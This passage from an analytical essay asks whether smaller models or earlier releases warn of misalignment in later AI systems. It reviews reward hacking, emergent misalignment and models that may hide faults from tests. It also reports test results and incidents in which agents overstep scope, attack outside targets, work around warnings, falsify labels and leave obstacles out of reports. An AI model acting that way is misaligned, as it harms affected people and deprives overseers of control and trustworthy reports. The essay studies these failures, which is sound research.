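Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputes two of the steps. He isn't convinced that greater individual intelligence explains human success, since culture may explain much of it. He also denies that evolution had been selecting for human-like abilities all along. He argues that for most of the history of life, an animal gained little from being better at the things that make humans powerful. Selection began to favor those things only late, and progress from then on was fairly smooth. It looks like a jump only on a graph that begins hundreds of millions of years earlier. He doesn't expect a similar jump in AI, because developers are trying to make systems useful the whole time.

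The neuron counts support Yudkowsky's claim that no great redesign was necessary, but they don't settle the dispute. A threefold increase in an organ that uses as much energy as the brain is a large change, and we would expect it if selection had begun to favour intelligence strongly. Christiano's last step is also open to question, because developers always want useful systems but keep changing what they reward.

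Both men are arguing about capability, and their arguments would need a further step to support a conclusion about motives. As in Soares's story, an ape could grow more capable while its wants stayed the same. The gap between its wants and fitness would show only once it was clever enough to satisfy those wants without serving fitness.

If misalignment increases gradually with model size, smaller models should show weaker or rarer forms of what appears in larger ones, and developers could extrapolate the trend. If misalignment appears only above a threshold size, models below it should show none, however many developers test. Those models could still have motives that are precursors to misalignment, which developers would miss if they only counted bad actions.

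### An early test with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this on small agents trained by reinforcement learning in four simulated settings: road traffic that includes some self-driving cars; an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas; insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes; and the Atari game Riverraid. For each setting, they wrote a true reward, representing what a designer would want, and at least one flawed reward, with nine flawed rewards in all. They trained the agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones.

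The flaws were realistic. Some rewards included the right considerations but gave one too little weight. Others replaced what mattered with a plausible measure of it, such as the average speed of cars instead of the average length of a commute. One measured speed only near a junction, as a city might if it could not afford sensors everywhere.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. With five of the nine rewards, agents scored badly on the true reward. Four of those five showed an abrupt shift, which the researchers call a phase transition.

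The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road, where the agent controls a car that has to merge and is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge as intended, slowing the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to park the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake. It also made the average commute much longer, because the people on the slip road could not reach their destinations. Nothing in the smaller agents' driving suggested that larger ones would do this.

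In the epidemic, the agent's reward covered public health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble, which kept both infections and restrictions low on average but would have been hard to defend to the public. The insulin agent got worse without a sudden shift. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk more than smaller ones did, but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than the emergencies it prevented.

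Pan and colleagues also varied how long the agents trained, which allows a rare comparison between smaller models and earlier checkpoints. In Riverraid, one flawed reward put too little weight on flying smoothly. As training went on, the true reward rose along with the flawed one, then fell. Yet what appears to be the same flawed reward was one of the four that did no harm as the networks grew. So a developer who looked for warning signs in smaller agents could have reached the opposite conclusion about the reward from one who looked in later checkpoints.

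The researchers also tried using the well-behaved small agents to check others. A program compared an unknown agent's actions with those of a trusted small or medium-sized agent and flagged large differences. One detector scored 89 per cent on a traffic task and 45 per cent on the epidemic task, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector in the main results scored below 60 per cent in at least one test.

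These results show that thresholds can occur, but they only partly resemble human evolution. Pan and colleagues added the flaws by hand, and their larger agents pursued what training rewarded more effectively than the smaller ones did. Humans, by contrast, pursued things that natural selection had not rewarded as such. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and it was not obvious that language models would behave the same way.

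### Emergent misalignment and model size

The newer studies of size mostly concern emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that this effect grew with model size in their insecure-code runs. The correlation across thirteen models was 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This figure uses an estimate of 200 billion weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The smallest models barely changed. The two open models that became misaligned in both runs each have more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect requires a minimum capacity.

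When the models were trained on reckless medical advice, even the small ones became misaligned. The threshold disappeared, and the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Much the same models therefore fit the threshold prediction on one set of training data and the gradual prediction on another. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Chua and colleagues (2025) also found more misalignment in the larger model when they compared models from one family. After training on medical data, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time, against 0 to 9 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version.

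Small models might also look safe because they started out less aligned and so had less alignment to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the better aligned a model was at the start, the more its alignment fell, even after they controlled for model size.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a gradual pattern with a different method. In self-distillation, a model answers a request that includes an extra cue, then learns to give the same answer without the cue. They repeated this many times on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The cue could be as innocent as the word "Excellent". On a separate test, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B complied with rose from 31 to 97 per cent. The problem was more severe in larger models, across Qwen3 models with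 0.6 to 32 billion weights. However, the test measures willingness to comply, which is different from having goals of one's own.

The trend does not appear in the broadest comparison. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Scores run from 0, where fine-tuning changed nothing, to 1, where the model became as bad as the measure allows. Model size explains very little in their results. They also cite earlier work, including *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025), as showing that the effect occurs across model families and sizes.

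| Model | Weights (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |

Two of these rows need caution. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method may not have reached most of the parts that matter. But the comparisons within families don't support a trend either. The two Gemma 3 models are tied, and the larger Qwen3 model shifted slightly less than the smaller one.

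Part of the disagreement may come from the range of model sizes. Domingues and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein say that their correlation comes mainly from the largest models. Size range doesn't explain why Chua and colleagues and Domingues and colleagues found opposite orders among the Qwen3 models. The two studies used different data and different questions, and either could be responsible. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's work a second run of the same model sometimes led to a different conclusion.

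### Reward hacking and model size

Reward hacking often gets rarer as models improve. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it in coding agents by comparing their scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden ones. Weak and strong agents did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests because they had written brittle code to fit the visible ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability rose but never reached zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with model size. Hacking remained at 11.9 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model, even with the paper's improved reward design and clean data.

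This can be consistent with the results of Pan and colleagues, whose larger agents did the hacking, because agents may exploit a flawed test for different reasons. A weak coding agent fits its code to the visible tests because it can't write the real program. The large traffic agent could have merged, but it had found something that scored better. A small model's hacking therefore need not be a milder version of a large model's. Size may hardly matter when the exploit is easy for models of every size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights learned to exploit a weak grader of medical answers at comparable rates.

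Tests on a small model can even suggest that a treatment helps when it makes a larger model worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines the effect of training models with known faults to be more consistent. In models of 7 to 20 billion weights, this reduced reward hacking in 58 per cent of runs. At 70 billion, no run showed a reduction, and reward hacking rose by an average of 23 per cent. The paper suggests that larger models carry out the hacking strategy more coherently, so the training stabilises it. The 70-billion result rests on only ten runs for each type of fault, but if it holds, it fits neither simple prediction.

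### How a metric can create a threshold

A sudden jump in a graph may come from the way researchers measure success. Suppose that cheating on some task takes ten steps, and that a series of ever larger models gets each step right 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. The skill improves evenly, but the chance of getting all ten steps right is the single-step chance raised to the tenth power, which gives about 0.1, 0.6, 3, 11 and 35 per cent. A researcher who records only successful cheating will see almost none in the first three models and then a steep rise.

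A cut-off has the same effect. In the usual test for emergent misalignment, another AI model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. If four models of increasing size typically score 90, 70, 50 and 25, the first three have a misalignment rate of zero and the fourth has a rate near 100%, even though the average score fell with each increase in size.

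Domingues and colleagues found that some models scored zero for misalignment on the eight questions that most studies use, even though a more detailed measure detected a change. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but had shifted by 0.18 towards discrimination on the more detailed measure. Models trained on one set of bad mathematics also scored 0.00 on the eight questions, but had shifted by 0.31 towards deception.

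The 200-billion-parameter threshold in Schreiber and Goldstein's results looks less solid given how they classify models. They call a model consistently misaligned if the difference from its twin is statistically significant in both runs. Qwen3-235B met this criterion, with differences of 1.02 and 1.21 points. Llama-3.1-70B did not, because its difference of 0.99 in one run was not significant, although the other run gave 2.06. Llama's average difference was larger than Qwen's, and only the requirement of significance in both runs kept it from being classified as consistently misaligned.

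The line also depends on which weights one counts, a problem like the one with the elephant. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. Qwen uses about 22 billion and DeepSeek about 37 billion, while Llama-3.1-70B uses all 70 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein count total weights, reasoning that all of them may influence what the model learns in fine-tuning. That is defensible, but if one counts only the weights used for each piece of text, Llama is the largest of the three and the threshold disappears.

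A finer measure can sometimes give a warning that a coarser one misses. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model against tests that it could cheat. At intervals they showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how. Some checkpoints cheated less than 5 per cent of the time but did well on all three questions. Twenty steps after such a checkpoint, the model cheated 37 per cent of the time on average. These checkpoints are stages of a training run, not models of different sizes, but the same kind of questioning would work for comparing sizes.

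The metric can't explain every threshold. Commute time in the traffic simulation is a smooth quantity, but it still got suddenly worse because the car had stopped merging. Sometimes the abrupt measure also matters more. If sabotage takes ten steps, the victim cares whether all ten succeeded, though knowing the chance of success at each step would help with early warning.

### Siblings and Neanderthals

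A small model trained beside a large one is at best its sibling, not its ancestor in the biological sense, because the two start from separate random weights and nothing passes from one to the other. When developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, as they often do, the descent runs from large to small.

Sibling models can still be informative, just as studying living animals can help us understand hunger in extinct apes. A fault found in every size of every model family probably comes from the shared method, so the next large model will probably have it too. The universal effect of reckless medical advice is a reasonable candidate for such a fault. We can't make the same inference from a fault that appears in one size but not the next. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, draws no general conclusion about scale from the reward-hacking rates of different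 models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

Neanderthals are a harder case because their brains were as large as those of modern humans. They also had some of the largest brains relative to body size of any *Homo* species, although *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that they and modern humans evolved this trait by distinct routes. Neanderthals left stone tools and hearths but no farms or cities, whereas if brain size were what mattered, they should have been about as powerful as modern humans and about as likely to pursue goals that diverge from reproductive fitness.

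The same difficulty is worse with modern humans. People had brains as large as today's well over 100,000 years ago, and for nearly all of the time since, they had no reliable contraception and lived much as other foragers did. Brain size stayed about the same when the old drives began to reduce fitness, so the best-known example of the split between drives and fitness isn't an effect of size, or at least not of size alone.

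AI has cases like this too. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are the same size and come from the same pretrained weights, but R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that on one test of reward hacking with software tools, DeepSeek-V3 hacked the reward in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent.

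## Ancestors as previous model generations

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero differ in how developers trained them, and changes in training also account for much of the difference between one commercial release and the next. When the ancestor is a previous model generation, each release corresponds to a species. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two OpenAI models from 2026, are then roughly like an ape and an early human. The outer loop consists of the developers' work between training runs and the choices of customers, whose spending helps determine which products get a successor.

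People rely on this mapping whenever they ask whether a chatbot's misconduct foreshadows something worse in later models. It also has the best-observed ancestors of the five mappings. Many people use a released model in situations its developers never thought of, so there are many chances to discover misconduct.

### What one release passes to the next

A new release inherits most directly from an old one when developers continue training the old model's weights. The new release is then a later checkpoint of the old one, and it keeps the old drives unless the new training removes them. Developers also start new runs from random weights, in which case no drives pass directly from one model to the other.

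The next model still inherits the code and training methods. These contain no motives, but they can produce the same motive in both models. If training rewards answers that people like, and one model learns to flatter, a model that starts from random weights and goes through the same training will probably learn to flatter too. Similarly, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved similar body shapes independently because fast swimming favours that shape. Developers can remove a drive that came with the old weights by starting again from random weights, but this doesn't remove a drive that the reward creates each time.

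Training data can also pass behaviour from one model generation to the next. Most of it is human writing, but that can include what people wrote about earlier models, so a chatbot's notorious outburst may become part of what its successors learn about chatbots. Models copy behaviour more closely when they train on text that other models wrote. In distillation, developers train one model to reproduce another's answers, and the student can pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on. The student's behaviour can drift a long way, as it did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' self-distillation experiments. Developers who train a new release on an old one's answers would normally filter out the bad ones first, but filtering can miss a bias too slight to notice in any single answer.

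Older models also help to judge newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's safety tests, describes two examples. GPT-5.4 Thinking checked Astra's written reasoning for signs that it was tailoring its behavior to please its overseers, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether simulated work sessions looked real. Both were used for testing, but developers can also use an older model as a reward model, which scores a new model's answers during training. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident prose, the new model learns to sound confident, even if the two share no weights and the new one is never trained on the older one's writing. An older model can also do a different kind of harm by missing a fault, which then remains in the new model.

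When two releases don't share weights, a proxy drive seems most likely to pass from one to the other through model-written text and reward models. Code mostly recreates the conditions in which a drive forms.

Some models now do part of the research that goes into their successors, so they could interfere with them in ways no ape could have interfered with its descendants. In a passage from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI warns that a model could alter test results or generate unsuitable training data. If its changes got past automated checks and human review, they could compromise the safety measures for future models.

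Lines of descent are also less tidy in AI than in animals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that AI developers share innovations so freely that lineages become tangled, as they do among bacteria that swap genes. A competitor's product may therefore be as much an ancestor of a model as the developer's own previous release, and a developer who studies only its own older models may miss the most relevant precursor.

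### Domestication

AI developers watch their models and retrain or withdraw the ones that misbehave, whereas during human evolution nobody checked what the apes wanted or bred only from those with suitable motives.

Boudry and Friederich base their paper on this difference. They answer Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the difference. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The resulting traits depend on who or what does the selecting, which Lewontin's conditions don't specify.

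Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. People decided what to build and release when GPT-5 followed GPT-4, so GPT-4 did not produce its successor by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would have gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous. They also don't equate domesticated with safe. Breeders made some fighting dogs vicious on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI.

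Paul Christiano applied the comparison to alignment in 2022. He considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training because developers can shape training deliberately, and he thinks animal breeding is a better one. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He finds it plausible that the breeding programme would break down only far beyond current human abilities if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running it carefully.

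Dogs are the usual evidence for this view. They descend from wolves, yet most live among people without attacking anyone, and the exceptions are mostly from breeds that people selected for aggression. This comparison judges dogs by what breeders selected for, and they come fairly close to that target. They would fail if judged by whether they try to spread their genes, but that was never the breeders' goal.

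Developers also have better tools than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or a lucky combination of genes, but a developer using gradient descent does not. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English, but a developer can write out thousands of examples of the desired behaviour and train a model on them.

If breeding is the right comparison, a fault in an older release is weaker evidence about its successors than the same fault in an ape would be, because the breeder has seen the fault and acted on it. A wolf that bites is good evidence about the next generation of wolves, but weaker evidence about a line of dogs whose owners stopped breeding from the biters.

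### Selecting only what shows

One reply to Christiano is that dogs turned out well but might behave differently with far more power. A superintelligent dog might still love people, but it might also fill the world with ideal owners who have endless time for walks, and change or replace the existing ones. In that case, affection for people would be a proxy drive that worked well as long as the dog had few options. Christiano's confident claim covers only the present range of human behaviour, while Soares is arguing about what happens outside it.

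Another reply is that breeders can select only for what they can see. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. Darwin was explaining why nature should achieve more than breeders, but for AI his remark is a warning. Breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Critics of the breeding comparison give the tiger as another example. Its coat is bright orange to human eyes but works as camouflage, because the deer it hunts have trouble telling orange from green. The coat was shaped by what deer could see, so its colour was free to vary in a way they couldn't.

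Suppose a developer can choose among 100 candidate models, of which 20 have a dangerous fault, and tests reveal the fault in 10 of those 20. Discarding those 10 reduces the share of models with the fault from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent (10 of the remaining 90). But the share that fails the tests falls from 10 per cent to zero, so the developer appears to have eliminated the fault. Running the same tests again will not reveal it in the 10 faulty models that remain.

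This example doesn't require a model to deceive anyone, but Boudry and Friederich consider a case in which an AI system understands how humans are selecting and hides its selfish motives. They object that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what selection was supposed to explain. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if selfishness also grew over many generations without provoking an effective response from developers, and say they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

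Boudry and Friederich's objection weakens Hendrycks's argument, which needs selection between models to create the selfishness. It does less to weaken the arguments of Soares or of Hubinger and colleagues, because in their accounts the unwanted goal forms within a single training run, and selection between releases only has to fail to remove it. Boudry and Friederich say that their argument does not rule out other catastrophic kinds of AI deception.

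Customers can also shape models through what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without planning to by favouring certain animals. If users stay with the assistant that flatters them, flattering models will prosper even if no developer set out to make one, and a developer who corrects the flattery may lose money.

### What earlier releases should show

The mapping predicts that earlier releases will show precursors in their behaviour. A released model can do real damage, and it meets many situations in which a proxy drive conflicts with the developer's wishes. It may also be too weak to hide what it does. Developers respond to the faults people notice, so those faults should become rarer or disappear in the next release.

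A fault that disappears between model generations may have been cured, meaning that the motive behind it is gone or much weaker. It may instead have been concealed, meaning that the motive is still there but the model no longer acts on it where developers look. Hubinger and colleagues expected slips to vanish within a training run for the same two reasons. The two are harder to tell apart between releases, because developers may change the model, the training and the tests all at once.

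The way developers build tests can also make a newer model seem to have fixed an older one's failures. Two equally good models might each fail a random tenth of all prompts. If the developer builds a test from the prompts that the older model failed, the older model will fail all of them and the newer one only about a tenth. OpenAI built some of its benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's lower scores on one set of hostile prompts were to be expected, because other models had written those prompts to defeat earlier models.

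### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its security, alignment training and alignment thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol came out before these changes and GPT-6 Astra after them, so they are a good pair to compare.

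All the figures in the table come from OpenAI's system card for Astra. Apollo Research ran the test in the last row, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Misconduct in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
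| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The Hugging Face breach prompted the planted-target test. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems, some perhaps impossible, and placed an easier target nearby that was not part of the assignment. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of its runs.

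There is decent evidence that Astra's behaviour really improved. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to match this test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It wrote the tests with the automated reviewer and the warnings after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on them. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI also compared the two models on only the tasks where neither model's written reasoning showed any suspicion of a test, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

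The case for concealment rests mostly on how often Astra suspects it is being tested. Its reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding sessions, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced the suspicion in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. This weakens the 57 per cent comparison, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

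On the planted-target test, however, Astra's remarks about being tested mostly concerned whether the problem was deliberately impossible. Unlike Astra, Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built. Astra's zero is therefore hard to attribute to recognising the trap, unless it did so without saying so.

Astra's record in routine coding is more mixed. Serious flags fell by about half, from 73 to 34 in 54,218 tasks, while results in several other tests fell to zero. Developers would produce this pattern if they fixed faults one at a time as they found them. A monitor that regularly raised a few false alarms would also produce it, because both counts would stay above zero however well the models behaved. False alarms would not explain why flags for searching for credentials became more common in Astra. The results suggest that the faults were partly fixed, but they can't show how much was also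 concealed.

### A fault that became more common

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the opposite result. It had put Astra and two earlier OpenAI models into simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests and counted how often they completed an unrequested attack on outside software suppliers. Sol, one of the earlier models, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and Astra in 29.2 per cent. The simulations involved no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

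GPT-5.5 scored zero, but on a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, so the apparent steady climb across the three releases may not be real. Zero in a hypothetical 50 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent, which is roughly Sol's.

Part of the rise from Sol to Astra may reflect skill. If both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, they would complete attacks in about 6 and 29 per cent of runs even if they were equally willing to attack. The gap in skill is large. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes another AISI test, an attack on a simulated company network, which Astra completed in all 11 runs that were not cut short and Sol never completed. A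 setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because AISI reports that Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned activities other than completed attacks at a higher rate than Sol.

AISI mainly cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. In OpenAI's tests, such awareness could make a model look better than it is, but in AISI's it could make one look worse, because a model that believes nothing is real has less reason to hold back. That belief would still be a poor excuse in practice, because it can be mistaken. OpenAI's system card mentions earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting out of bounds.

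The system card describes an earlier run of the test in which Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security, it sometimes treated this reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

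OpenAI trains Astra to pause for confirmation before consequential actions, so its habit of asking may well come from correction. If so, the correction changed what the model does before it oversteps but didn't reliably stop it from overstepping. OpenAI attributes most misalignment in coding to eagerness to finish the task combined with a generous reading of what the user allows. That eagerness is a good candidate for a proxy drive that persists between releases, because training nearly always rewarded finishing the task and the drive only shows when the quickest way to finish is outside the permitted scope.

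The history of AISI's test also supports the view that a competitor's model can be an ancestor. AISI based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects. AISI had itself run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took 2. Someone who wanted advance notice of Astra's behaviour would have learned more from Mythos 5 than from Sol, OpenAI's own earlier release.

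A test built from an ancestor's faults can only find those same faults. AISI concludes that past incidents are valuable for assessing new models, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown. It calls this an urgent and open technical question.

### The release that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done.

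The pause reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* is an example of the breeder's veto. It also shows how correcting one trait can disturb another. The article describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. A model that gives up less easily has more chances to overstep, so a developer who trains against laziness may also strengthen the eagerness that leads to overstepping.

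Because of the veto, the public sees only the models that passed. A researcher who compared only releases would go from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 and miss that scope and honesty had got worse in between, though in this case OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. More reviews give developers more chances to catch a fault, but they also mean that more of the informative failures will happen in models that outsiders never use.

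Anthropic has also raised its published rating of the risk from misalignment, from "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5 to "low" in the one for Claude Opus 5.5. Such a rating is harder to interpret than a rate on a fixed test. A developer might raise it because the model behaves worse, because the model could do more damage with the same behaviour, or because the developer trusts its own tests less.

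AISI uses a fixed test to check whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in four leading models, though two of Anthropic's often refused to take part in the research. AISI later found no sabotage by Astra either, and very few refusals. The test has so far given researchers no sabotage to trace from earlier models to later ones, so Astra's result doesn't show that a fault was fixed or hidden. It could mean that the models have no motive for sabotage, or that none of them has yet met conditions that would bring the motive out.

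GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. According to the parts of its system card that thezvi quotes, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of suspecting it was being tested and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone don't show this, but the increased suspicion does make a good score weaker evidence of alignment.

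The omitted obstacles are the more useful clue for the ancestor question because poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, and a form of it reappeared in the next release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* says that OpenAI planned to keep the withheld model's base and train it further with reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. If GPT-6.2 came from that base, it may have inherited the fault with the weights, or the same training could have produced the fault again. OpenAI could find out by putting a fresh base through the same training and checking whether the fault comes back.

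## Within-lifetime learning as the training run

When developers start a model from random weights, it gets their code and methods but nothing that earlier models learned. A human baby starts in a similar position. It inherits a genome with instructions for building a brain, but has to learn its parents' language and most of what they know from scratch. In this comparison, a training run corresponds to one person's life instead of the history of a species.

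Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out the mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* and calls it "genome = code". In his example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, a lifetime's learning to the training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained player. Engineers write the code, whereas evolution produced the genome, so Byrnes describes the process as "intelligent design, not evolution".

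If within-lifetime learning is the training run, the weaker ancestor of an adult human is a child. An earlier hominid is the product of a separate run with older code.

| Human side | If a run is the history of a species | If a run is one life |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers revising the code |
| Genome | Weights | Training code |
| Learning during a life | The trained network's own thinking | Gradient descent |
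| Hominid | Earlier checkpoint | Model from a run of older code |
| Child | No clear counterpart | Earlier checkpoint |

### Byrnes's three conditions

Byrnes is interested in how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come about, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some researchers expect it to arise as the human brain did, through an automated search that finds an intelligent design. Byrnes says that this evolution analogy has three parts:

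- "Outer + Inner": people write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches for an inner algorithm, the trained model.
- "Outer As Lead Designer": the outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and the people who wrote it can't tell how the result works.
- "Inner As AGI": the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, and can answer a question without the outer algorithm running.

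Natural selection and the human brain meet all three conditions. In particular, someone who gets a hard question can think about it without waiting for natural selection to improve their descendants.

Learning within a lifetime fails the "Inner As AGI" condition. The outer algorithm is the brain's innate way of learning, and the inner one is the knowledge, ideas and habits it has built up so far. The inner algorithm isn't enough by itself, because people have to keep learning even to follow a conversation. Byrnes says a person who stopped learning would be like an amnesiac. He thinks AGI will probably work the same way, needing what it learns in the first half of a task to do the second half.

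He also doubts that automated search will do most of the designing of AGI's learning algorithm. Search is good at producing programs that need little compute to run and are extremely complicated, such as one that labels photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on fairly simple principles, and people designed all the well-known ones. The Wright brothers likewise took ideas from soaring birds without running an automated search over flying machines.

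Language models are a difficult case for Byrnes. He was writing when GPT-3 was current, and he notes that it doesn't learn as people do. Developers still usually fix a language model's weights before release, and the model keeps track of a long task through the text in its context. Gradient descent also produced most of the network's internal design. If models like this reach AGI with fixed weights, they will meet all three of Byrnes's conditions for the evolution analogy to hold. He expects they would need a different kind of learning to get there.

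Another, independent reason to compare a training run with a lifetime is that gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking, as learning adjusts a brain. Natural selection changes the brain only through the genes.

### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of DNA. Each base pair can take four forms, so recording one takes two bits. The whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

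An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing just one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, almost 17,000 times the size of the genome. The real gap is larger, because synapses vary in strength and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

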